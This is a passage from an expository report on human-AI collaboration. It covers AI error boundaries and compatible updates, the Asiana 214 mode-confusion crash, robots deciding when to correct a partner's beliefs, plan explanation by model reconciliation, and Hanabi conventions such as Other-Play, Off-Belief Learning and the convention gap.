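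Suppose 80% of a team's cases are common and 20% are rare. The AI is right on 95% of the common cases and 50% of the rare ones, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. The person is right on 80% of each kind. If the person accepts the AI's answer on common cases and overrules it on rare ones, the team is right on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which is better than either partner alone.

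A person who has the boundary backwards, and trusts the AI only on the rare cases, would lower the team's accuracy to 74%, worse than if either partner worked alone. Smaller mistakes reduce accuracy less. The team is right 89% of the time if the person recognizes only half of the rare cases, or if they recognize all of them but wrongly treat a quarter of the common cases as rare.

Bansal and colleagues created a game to see how people learn an error boundary. In the game, workers on an assembly line decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could either accept it or press a button to compute the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and using the button earned nothing, so accepting paid off on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The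 researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so workers could score well only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

Workers' decisions improved over time, but not always steadily. In one worker's game, the AI, called Marvin, was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to overrule Marvin on those but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. After further losses, the worker learned that Marvin was wrong about the blue ones too. The worker then made one more mistake on a red one before realizing that colour didn't matter, and made no errors after that.

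People learned simple error boundaries more easily. Teams earned more when Marvin failed on objects with one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. They also earned less when each object had more visible features, because people had more possible patterns to consider.

Workers found Marvin's errors harder to learn when they were partly random. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and right about all the others, and workers still improved over time. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, and the share of workers who made the best decision stayed close to half throughout. The payoffs may have contributed, because accepting Marvin's answer outside the pattern earned an average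 of 1 cent instead of 4, so workers had less to gain from learning the pattern and received more misleading feedback.

Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed workers who tried but never found the pattern, so the results probably make learning look somewhat easier than it is.

Partial observability can make a regular error boundary look random. A hospital's AI may have a patient's latest test results, while the doctor knows that the patient has stopped taking their medicine. If the AI fails whenever patients skip their medicine, the doctor can learn this and correct for it. But if it fails whenever a certain test result is high, and the doctor never sees that result, its mistakes will look random to the doctor. More experience won't help unless the doctor can see the result or something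 correlated with it.

### When an update moves the boundary

Suppose a new version of the AI is right on 90% of both common and rare cases, which raises its overall accuracy from 86% to 90%. But the person still accepts its answers on common cases and overrules it on rare ones, so the team is now right on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88% of cases, down from 92%.

| | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 86% | 90% |
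| Team, if the person overrules the AI on rare cases | 92% | 88% |
| Team, if the person always accepts the AI's answer | 86% | 90% |

Only half of this loss comes from the person's outdated belief. If they learned about the change and always accepted the AI's answer, the team would still be right only 90% of the time, two percentage points lower than before. The new AI is worse on the common cases, where the team depended on it, and its improvement on the rare cases does not make up for this.

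The person may also be slow to discover the change. Someone who handles the rare cases without looking at the AI's answers gets no evidence that those answers have improved. They may notice more mistakes on the common cases, but these would give them reason to trust the new version less.

A different update could have reached the same 90% without any of these problems. If the AI stayed at 95% on common cases and improved from 50% to 70% on rare ones, the person could carry on as before and the team would still be right 92% of the time. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if it fits the user's experience with the previous version. They found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose a training objective that adds a penalty for errors on cases the old version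 got right.

The arithmetic assumes that the person either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it, and can tell common cases from rare ones. In practice, people may combine the AI's answer with their own view, and common and rare cases are often harder to tell apart. Researchers know fairly little about which kinds of error people learn most easily. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little previous work had compared patterns of AI error.

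### Mode confusion and Asiana Flight 214

A machine can also change its behaviour during a task without a software update. Many machines have modes, which are settings that make them respond differently to the same situation. Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about which mode the machine is in or what it does in that mode.

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, describes the sequence of events.

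The plane was too high as it approached the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed". But the plane was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled the plane's speed, and none of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change.

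At 500 feet the plane was at the right speed of 137 knots, but its engines were at idle and it was slowing down. It was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the correct path. Under the airline's procedures, the crew should have abandoned the landing. They realized at about 200 feet that the plane was too low and too slow, but did not try to climb away until it was below 100 feet, which was too late for the plane to do so.

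According to KQED, Asiana argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the plane fast enough. The pilot flying was a captain training on the 777. Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that he expected the autothrottle to come out of idle by itself before the plane became too slow. At about 200 feet, his instructor saw how low they were and thought the autothrottle might not be working.

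The crew missed the change to HOLD, which is a failure of situation awareness. The trainee also had a faulty mental model of what the autothrottle would do at low speed, so even if he had noticed the word HOLD, he might still have expected the engines to speed up. The instructor guessed that the autothrottle had broken down, but it was doing what its designers intended in that mode.

The NTSB found several causes of the accident besides mode confusion. The probable cause included the crew's poor management of the descent, their unintended deactivation of the automatic speed control, their inadequate monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing. Contributing factors included fatigue and a complicated system that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training did not explain well enough, which made mode errors more likely. In their presentation to the NTSB, investigators also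 said that Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and that more manual flying would have improved pilots' skills.

The autothrottle followed fixed rules, and Boeing could have described them fully in a manual. A pilot who knew the rules and saw which mode was active could have predicted what the autothrottle would do. People who work with a language model have no such manual, because the model's developers cannot list in advance everything it will do.

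### How people model a conversational partner

In 2020, in an early study of how people model a less predictable AI, Katy Gero and colleagues asked people to think aloud while playing a cooperative word-guessing game with an AI agent. They then surveyed a larger group after they had played. Players who won more often had better estimates of what the agent could do. Good estimates may have helped them win, or they may have seen more of the agent's abilities in the games that went well. The researchers argued that people need to observe how an AI behaves as well as understand the technology behind it.

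In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft developers who build systems out of several language-model agents. The developers thought of these systems as teams of specialists, such as assistants and reviewers. They also described errors that spread from one agent to the next and agents that got stuck in unproductive loops.

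Thinking of AI agents as a team helps people divide up work, but it may also mislead them. People expect a human reviewer to catch mistakes that the author missed. If the writer and the reviewer are copies of the same model, they may share blind spots, as the copies that misread the same Hanabi player did. The interviews do not show whether developers rely too much on AI reviewers for this reason, and developers at one technology company probably understand these systems better than most users do.

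Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, looked for a link between how people think about an AI and how well they work with it. In their data, 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and talking to Llama raised it by 16.

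People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers. The people who did best alone did not always do best with the AI. The correlation between ability alone and ability with the AI was 0.34. It was 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone, whose ability the researchers could measure more precisely.

To find out what set the better collaborators apart, Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate each person's prompts for theory of mind. A high rating meant that the person seemed to consider what the AI knew and could do, and adapted the prompt accordingly. People with higher ratings did better with the AI but did not clearly do better alone. The evidence for a difference between the two conditions was fairly weak with the main rating (estimate 0.65, 95% interval 0.02 to 1.26) and stronger with a narrower definition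 of theory of mind (estimate 1.53, interval 0.48 to 2.57).

The AI also tended to give better responses when a person's rating was higher than usual for that person. General experience with chatbots cannot easily explain this, because a person's experience would hardly change from one question to the next.

A clear prompt might, however, earn a high rating and get a good response even if its author never thought about what the AI knew. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for prompt length and readability, among other things, but acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect. The ratings are also hard to check against human judgement, because individual human raters agreed very little. Most importantly, a high rating shows that a user considered what the AI knew, not that they were right about it. A user who carefully explains something the AI already knows could score well despite wrongly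 believing that the AI didn't know it.

To study whether people's beliefs are right, researchers need a record of what they believed at each step. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected such records from 25 pairs of people in *Humans' ALMANAC*. The pairs could communicate only by text, much as people do with a language model. One person had a map with a route marked on it and guided the other, who had to draw the route on a map that did not show it. In about half of the pairs, the guide could see the drawing in progress.

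The participants briefly described their thinking at three points during the task. Afterwards, they labelled each of their actions with what they had been doing, what they thought their partner intended and how clear the team's goal was. This produced 2,987 labelled actions, mostly messages and pen strokes.

Participants labelled their partner as having understood them and being aligned with them in about 67% of actions on average when the guide could see the drawing, and about 52% when the guide could not. This fits the idea that a shared view makes it easier to tell whether a partner has understood. But pairs differed widely and each group had only 12 or 13 of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

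Participants labeled their partner as having misunderstood for fewer than 4% of actions, yet they described about 12% of their actions as repairing a mistake or misunderstanding. Some of these repairs probably corrected the participants' own slips, such as a badly drawn line. Others may have followed misunderstandings that participants noticed only after the drawing had gone wrong.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether six language models could predict the participants' next actions and their labels. Knowing the labels helped the models predict people's actions, but the models had limited ability to infer people's reasoning on their own. The labels are also incomplete, because participants could not report facts they didn't know they were missing. Omissions of this kind were the most common mismatch in Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's game.

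## Actions and explanations that correct a partner's beliefs

People can't ask about a fact they don't know they are missing, so the partner who has it must decide whether to mention it. Suppose the robot has moved the cup from the cupboard to the table, and the person is about to need it. The robot thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the person missed the move. If so, they will waste 10 steps walking to the cupboard and back. A remark from the robot would cost the team 2 steps, because the person has to stop and listen. Speaking is worthwhile if

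p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the person is wrong, L is the loss this would cause and c is the cost of interrupting. Here 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than 2, so the robot should speak. It should stay silent if the chance is below 0.2.

The rule assumes that the person hears the remark and acts on it. If noise from the extractor fan reduces the chance of this to 60%, the expected saving falls from 3 steps to 1.8, and the robot should keep quiet or come closer first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* defines the value of a signal as how much it would reduce expected loss if the person used it optimally, and notes that people may misread it or give it the wrong weight. The saving of 3 steps is therefore an upper limit.

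The rule also compares speaking now with never speaking, but the robot can often wait. If it speaks only when the person takes a first step towards the cupboard, a mistaken person loses one step out, one step back and the 2 steps for the interruption. The person is mistaken 30% of the time, so the expected loss is 1.2 steps, compared with 2 for speaking at once and 3 for saying nothing. Waiting is riskier if the robot might lose sight of the person, or if the first wrong step can't be undone.

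*Value of Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning to questions. In its method, a language model estimates how much an answer would improve its later decisions, and asks the question only if the improvement is worth the user's time and effort.

### Leaving harmless mistakes alone

A person can be wrong about many things that make no difference to the task. In Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's tower game, a partner who corrected every mismatch would have interrupted about every 27 seconds.

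Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, built a household assistant that filters facts by how much they would change the person's plan. The assistant predicts what the person would do with their current beliefs and what they would do after hearing the fact. The score for sharing it is

KL(plan after ‖ plan before) − C.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and C is the penalty for speaking. In the cup example, the person goes to the table with probability 0.7 before the remark and 1 after it, so the divergence is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. A fact that wouldn't change what the person does scores −C, so the assistant doesn't mention it. This score is easier to calculate than the effect on the whole task, but it doesn't reflect the size of the loss, since the divergence would be about 0.36 whether the wasted trip took 10 steps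 or 100.

In simulated household tasks, a person working alone needed 55.8% more steps than a person with this assistant. An assistant that shared random facts the person didn't know did slightly better than a silent one, because it occasionally mentioned something useful. When Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 real people, the assistant that shared random facts did no better than the silent one, because participants stopped paying attention to it. Useless remarks can therefore do more harm than just interrupting, since the person may ignore later remarks, including useful ones.

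In *MindHelper*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) test whether AI systems can wait to help until they are needed. In one of their simulated homes, a man named David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing while he is busy with something else. Once he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot should fetch it from the refrigerator and give it to him.

Most of the models tested intervened far too rarely. GPT-5.4 stayed silent in 99.5% of the episodes in which nobody needed help, but intervened at the right time in only 10.6% of those in which somebody did. OneThinker never intervened, so it got a perfect score for silence. The benchmark averages the two rates, which gives a model that never intervenes a score of 50%, so the average alone is a poor measure of judgement.

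Zhang and colleagues' own system, MindClaw, keeps a table of where objects are and where each person thinks those objects are. It stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the episodes where help was needed and stayed silent in 99.9% of the others. It completed 14.4% of tasks, compared with 3.8% for GPT-5.4, and completed none without the table.

The benchmark also sets quite a strict standard for when the robot should step in. David has already searched in the wrong place by the time the robot helps, and a robot that could speak with little effort would do better to tell him as he set off. Waiting until a mistake blocks the task makes more sense when helping takes a lot of effort or the robot is unsure what the person wants.

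### Moving into view

A robot can also inform someone by letting them see what it is doing. Zahedi and colleagues call this implicit communication, in contrast to explicit communication, in which an agent states the information directly.

*Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (Hsu, Defranco and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot planner designed to correct a partner's beliefs in a cooking game. The person may spend a long time at the chopping board while the robot washes plates and watches the steak. The planner keeps one record of the kitchen's actual state and another of what the person has seen. It assumes that the person sees 120 degrees of their surroundings and needs three time steps to notice something in view. When an object leaves their view, the second record keeps its last-seen state until they look at the same place again and find it gone.

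The planner uses the second record to predict which job the person will do next. For example, someone who hasn't seen the robot pick up an onion may go and fetch one. The planner tries random short sequences of moves, looks for those that would change what the person has seen, and estimates how the rest of the task would go after each. The robot gets no separate reward for informing the person, so a detour is worthwhile only if it leads the person to choose a more useful job and saves more steps than it takes.

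The resulting behaviour resembles what people do in kitchens. In one layout, the robot walked beside the person for three time steps so that they would see the onion it was carrying. In another, it waited for the person to pass and turn round before it took a plate. Waiting like this would have prevented the problem with the last plate described at the start of this report.

In simulations of six kitchens, teams with this planner finished in an average of 152.1 actions, about 8% fewer than the 165.1 taken by teams with a planner that assumed the person could see everything. However, the simulated person chose jobs by the same rules that the planner used to predict those choices.

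Hsu and colleagues then had 27 people play in two of the kitchens. Participants chose the jobs, and the software moved them along the shortest path. They could interrupt a job, for example to put down a piece of meat after finding the grill occupied. In a kitchen with counters around three sides, people working with the new planner had a smaller gap between what they had seen and the true state of the kitchen, and they interrupted their jobs less often. In a kitchen with a central island, neither measure differed significantly. People there saw the whole room whenever they delivered a dish, so the robot had few false beliefs to correct.

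The drop in interruptions is stronger evidence than the knowledge gap, because the researchers calculated the gap from the planner's own record, not from participants' answers. Participants sometimes found the robot's movements confusing or inefficient, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to the approximations that let the planner run in real time. But even a well-chosen detour could look pointless to someone who doesn't realize the robot is making it for their benefit.

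### Showing a goal through movement

Movement can also reveal a robot's goal. Anca Dragan and colleagues formalized this in 2013 as legible motion, which maximizes the probability that an observer infers the robot's goal correctly. If a tissue and a cup are in nearly the same direction, the shortest path to the tissue could equally lead to the cup. A legible path bends away from the cup early, even though this makes it longer.

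*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from the robot's own goal to its guess about the user's goal. The paper studies robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps move the arm towards it. A user who can't tell whether the guess is right has to keep steering.

Their robot scores each possible movement a by

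L(a) = log π(a | θ*) − log max π(a | θ).

θ* is the robot's guess at the object the user wants, and the maximum covers all the other objects θ. π gives the probability that a user who wanted a particular object would make that movement. Suppose a user who wants the tissue would move straight ahead with probability 0.30, and one who wants the cup would do so with probability 0.25. Moving straight ahead then scores log(0.30 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.18. If the probabilities of veering away from the cup are 0.20 and 0.05, veering scores about 1.39. An observer who started with no idea which object the robot had guessed would give the tissue a probability of 0.80 after seeing the robot veer, compared with 0.55 after seeing it move straight ahead.

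The robot chooses the movement with the highest λL + Q, where Q is higher when the movement brings the arm closer to the object, and λ sets how much being understood matters. The robot also takes more control as it becomes more confident and gets nearer to the object. If the user lets go of the joystick, it takes over completely.

Twenty people tried a simulated version with two objects close together. The researchers paused each trial halfway through and asked which object the robot had inferred. Participants were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, little better than guessing. They were right 96% of the time with a moderate λ and 99% with a high one, but some found the robot too assertive at the high setting and preferred the moderate one.

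In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm. They exerted 27% less effort with legible assistance, but the average trial took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. They point out that legible motion could make such a mistake easier to notice, while the robot's greater control could make it harder to override.

A robot that describes its plan can apply the same principle. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025), a robot first mentions the steps that best distinguish its plan from the others the user considers possible. "I will navigate to the central corridor" rules out few plans, because many begin that way. "I will grab a red circle" rules out more. In a study of 10 people, participants guessed the robot's goal correctly 85% of the time after hearing about two of the plan's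 nine steps. To do as well, they needed about half the plan when the robot started with the last step, and nearly all of it when the robot started with the first. The participants could see the whole warehouse and knew what the robot could do, so they only had to work out its goal.

### Explaining a plan by correcting the person's model

Someone who knows the robot's goal may still find its plan strange. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the Fetch robot, which must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it can move safely. A person who doesn't know this would see the tucking as a wasted step. Restating the plan would not help, because the disagreement is about how the robot works.

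Their method uses two models. Mᴿ is the robot's model of the task, which includes the starting state, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. Mᴴ is the person's version of this model. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the cost of the best plan in that model. The robot's plan π is optimal in its own model, so C(π, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ). The plan needs explaining if C(π, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ), which means the person sees what looks like a better plan.

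An explanation is a set of corrections that make parts of Mᴴ match Mᴿ. It is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. The smallest such set is called a minimally complete explanation.

Suppose the robot carries a dish to the dining room along a back corridor, which takes 9 steps. The person thinks it could have used the main door in 4 steps or the side door in 6. They also think the route through the yard takes 7 steps but that its gate is locked. The robot knows that crates are blocking both doors, that the yard gate is open, and that a new fence has lengthened the yard route to 12 steps. The person's model and the robot's differ in four ways.

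| What the person has learned | Best route in the person's model | Does the corridor look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Main door, 4 steps | No |
| Main door blocked | Side door, 6 steps | No |
| Both doors blocked | Corridor, 9 steps | Yes |
| Both doors blocked, gate open | Yard, 7 steps | No |
| Both doors blocked, yard route takes 12 steps | Corridor, 9 steps | Yes |
| All four facts | Corridor, 9 steps | Yes |

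The minimally complete explanation is that both doors are blocked. The person still has two false beliefs about the yard, but these don't affect their judgement of the plan.

If the person later notices that the gate is open, however, the yard will look like a better route and the robot's choice will seem wrong again. The robot can prevent this by also explaining that the yard route now takes 12 steps. This longer explanation is called minimally monotonic because no further correction can undo it. The short version may be enough for a single delivery, but the longer one is safer if the partners will keep working together.

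The robot finds the short explanation by starting from the person's model and searching through sets of corrections, smallest first, until its plan is optimal in the corrected model. With ten differences between the two models, there are 1,024 possible sets, and the robot may have to solve a new planning problem for each. In one test problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The explanations were often short. In a block-stacking task with ten differences, they needed only two or three corrections, but in a delivery task with five differences they needed four or five, so the person had to hear all or nearly all of the corrections.

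### What the method assumes and what people do with it

The method needs a model of what the person believes, in the same format as the robot's own model. It also assumes that the person plans as well as the robot does. A weaker planner might hear that both doors are blocked and still not see that the corridor is the best route.

In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with people. They first asked 22 participants to explain a robot's route to a teammate whose map was out of date. Most explanations listed every difference between the maps, but when the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most were minimally complete. Participants generally agreed that correcting the map was necessary but were less sure it was enough. Some added notes comparing the chosen route's cost with those of the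 alternatives.

In a second study, 27 people judged whether a robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly. But participants also asked for one about a third of the time when the route was the best on their own map. The researchers attribute this to caution, which the scoring encouraged, and to people being imperfect planners. A robot that assumed people plan perfectly would have predicted no requests for explanations of those routes.

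A robot can avoid explaining by choosing a plan the person already expects, but that plan may be inefficient. In the second study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. Compromise routes averaged 8.5 with one correction, and routes that needed no explanation averaged 16. These averages come from different sets of problems, so they are only a rough guide to the trade-off. In the dining-room example, the robot can't choose the expected plan because it can't get through the main door.

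Several explanations can also tie for smallest. According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some corrections more than others that are equally good in theory, so counting corrections is not enough to choose between explanations.

Later work relaxes the assumption that the robot knows the person's model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations that work for several possible models at once. If the robot doesn't know whether the person has heard about the side door, it can mention both doors in case they haven't. The paper also questions whether explanations need to show that a plan is optimal, since no algorithm can always find the best plan for hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with discrete events. Learning the person's model from their behaviour is also difficult. *Model-Free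 Model Reconciliation* (2019) notes that people may be unable to give examples of what they expect the robot to do, and that a learned model may use concepts they don't share.

All of these methods treat the robot's model as correct. If the side door is clear and the robot's sensor is faulty, a successful explanation will pass the robot's mistake on to the person. The system in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026), built for a robot arm on a wheelchair, therefore lets the person correct the robot too. It has no stored model of the user. A language model infers the user's beliefs from their question and compares them with the robot's records.

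If a user asks why the robot can't open a drawer, the robot might answer that the drawer is already open. The user can reply that it is closed, and the robot corrects its record. If the robot has failed to see a cup, it can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view, or add the cup to its records because the user says it is there. The user can't fix every problem this way, since teaching the robot a new skill or type of object often takes an expert.

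On 40 test cases, each run three times, the system explained missing objects correctly every time. It was right 79% of the time when an action was impossible for some other reason, such as a door being closed. Many of its mistakes came from names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its IKEA product name, Bagganas, which the language model sometimes took to be a bag. Adding a short glossary raised the accuracy to 92%. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study on whether people find the explanations helpful.

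## Conventions that give actions and hints extra meaning

Partners need fewer words when they already agree on what an action means. When the storeroom team's messages could get lost, a message meant right and silence meant left. The opposite rule, with a message only for the left room, would have worked just as well. But if the AI and the person follow opposite rules and every message arrives, they go to different rooms every time. The team then loses 10 on each attempt instead of earning an average of 8.

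A convention is an agreement between partners that gives an action or message a meaning beyond its literal content. It lets partners share information with little communication, but a newcomer who doesn't know the convention may be worse off than with no message at all.

### Hanabi and private codes

Much of the research on conventions uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The players build a stack in each colour, from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5.

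On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or number and identifies all the matching cards in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, which players can recover by discarding. The score is the number of cards in the stacks, up to 25, but under the standard rules a third misplayed card ends the game with a score of zero.

Hints are scarce, so good players infer more from them than their literal content. Suppose the red stack has reached 2 and a partner points to a single red card. The hint literally means only that the card is red, but the partner chose it over many other possible actions, so the card is probably the red 3.

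AI agents also learn to give hints extra meaning, usually through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best such methods average 24.61 points out of 25 in Hanabi. But the game's rules don't determine what a hint should mean, so a red hint might come to mean "play your newest card" in one training run and "discard your oldest card" in another. Both pairs could play almost perfectly, but an agent from the first pair would play badly with an agent from the second.

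Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner one has never worked or trained with before. Researchers usually test it with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. Cross-play is easy to run because it needs no human participants. It is still informative about new partners, because an agent that can't work with another agent trained by the same method is unlikely to work with a stranger.

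### Other-Play

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play in 2020 to stop agents from settling on arbitrary codes. Suppose the storeroom AI can flash a red or blue light with no penalty, or point at a room and reduce the reward by 1. With self-play, one pair may learn that red means left, and another that red means right. Either code earns a reward of 8, so neither pair has a reason to point. If an AI from one pair then meets a partner from the other, they always split up and lose 10.

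Other-Play trains the agent with a relabelled copy of itself. In half the training games, the partner sees red when the agent flashes blue, and blue when it flashes red. A colour code therefore earns 8 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of −1. Always going left earns 5, and pointing earns 7. The agents learn to point, and an agent from another training run would understand them.

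Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the general formula. For two agents with policies π¹ and π², Other-Play maximizes

J_OP(π) = E[J(φ¹(π¹), φ²(π²))],

where J is the expected reward and φ¹ and φ² are random relabellings, one for each agent. A relabelling may swap only things that are interchangeable under the rules, such as the five colours in Hanabi.

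Other-Play requires the designer to know these symmetries in advance, and it can't help when partners must choose among interchangeable options. Benintendi and colleagues demonstrate this second limit with a game in which two players must pick the same one of five cards. Self-play agents always match their own partner, for example by always picking green, but they match agents from other runs only at the rate expected by chance. Other-Play agents do no better than chance even with their own partner, because the method removes the bad conventions without replacing them.

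### Off-Belief Learning

In 2021 Hu and colleagues published a second method, Off-Belief Learning, which controls what agents read into each other's past actions. It trains a series of agents, called levels, as follows:

1. The designer chooses a base policy. For level 1, this policy picks legal actions at random.
2. The agent estimates the hidden cards as if the base policy had chosen every past action in the game.
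3. The agent learns which action would earn the most from that point if both players followed the new policy for the rest of the game. To keep the learning consistent with step 2, the training software redraws the hidden cards from the agent's estimate and scores actions against the redrawn cards.
4. The finished policy becomes the base policy for the next level, and the process repeats.

A level-1 agent ignores the reasons for its partner's choices. For example, a partner may hint that a single card is red when the red stack has reached 2. Two of the ten red cards are on the stack, which leaves two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. If none of these is visible elsewhere, the chance that the card is a 3 is two in eight, or 25%. A partner who hints at random would be no more likely to point to a 3 than to a 5, so a level-1 agent keeps its estimate at 25% and probably won't play the card.

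A level-2 agent reads the same hint as if it came from a level-1 partner. Level-1 agents learn that hints earn points when they lead to good plays, so they don't hint at random. Suppose such a partner is three times as likely to give this hint when the card is a 3 as when it is any other red card. The two red 3s then have a combined weight of six, equal to that of the six other red cards, so the probability that the card is a 3 rises to 50%. A level-2 agent has more reason to save red hints for cards it wants its partner to play, so a level-3 agent can read them with still more confidence.

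These conventions are less arbitrary than those that self-play produces, because each level builds on a fixed policy below it and the series starts from the literal meaning of the hints.

### Measuring the convention gap

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how much better players do than the literal content of the hints would allow. For every card that someone plays, they calculate the probability that it won't fit on a stack, using only the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate:

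gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

N is the number of cards played, p̂ᵢ is the calculated failure probability of card i, and yᵢ is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it didn't.

In their worked example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and has a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. The player can also see a red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and a blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The other cards in the player's own hand arrived after those hints, so they add no information. This leaves the following unseen copies:

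| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (stack at 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue (stack at 3) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The card is equally likely to be any of these eight copies. Only three of them, the red 2 and the two blue 4s, would fit, so p̂, the estimated chance of failure, is 5/8. If players who take such risks fail less than 62.5% of the time, the gap is positive.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what they have seen and heard in the game, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. A partner who picked one of the player's cards at random and named its colour or number would meet the last condition. When all three conditions hold, every shuffle that fits the record of the game is equally likely, so p̂ is the true chance of failure. In about two million simulated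 plays that met the conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points.

The human pairs came from 425 games on hanab.live, a public website. The people with AI partners were 228 participants in an earlier study. The AI pairs followed fixed rules, and the Off-Belief agents played with copies of themselves. The gaps in the table are in percentage points, and some don't exactly match the other columns because of rounding.

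| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based AI pairs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-Belief level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-Belief level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-Belief level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-Belief level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-Belief level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

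Higher Off-Belief levels take more risks than level 1, judged by literal information alone, yet they fail less often. People in human pairs also did better than if they had always played the safest card in their hand, the one with the lowest p̂. Those cards would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the cards they chose.

People's success depended heavily on which AI they played with. Two of the three AIs in the earlier study, called Full and Intentional, chose hints to prompt particular actions from the person. The third, Outer, gave new information about a playable card when it could, without accounting for how the person would react. People took similar risks with all three, with predicted failure rates of 38% to 41%. But they failed 14.4% of the time with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer. The difference between Outer and the other two also held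 when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same person's games with different partners.

Outer's hints gave slightly more literal information than the other AIs' hints, ruling out more possibilities across the person's whole hand. But when people played a card right after a hint from Outer, the play failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% for the other two AIs. People seem to have inferred intentions that Outer had not chosen its hints to convey.

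People may have made a similar mistake with cards that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs, such cards had a predicted failure rate of 68.5% but failed only 22.3% of the time. With AI partners, the predicted rate was 72.2% and the actual rate was 84.3%, so people did worse than chance. They may have been relying on conventions the AI didn't follow.

### What a positive gap does not prove

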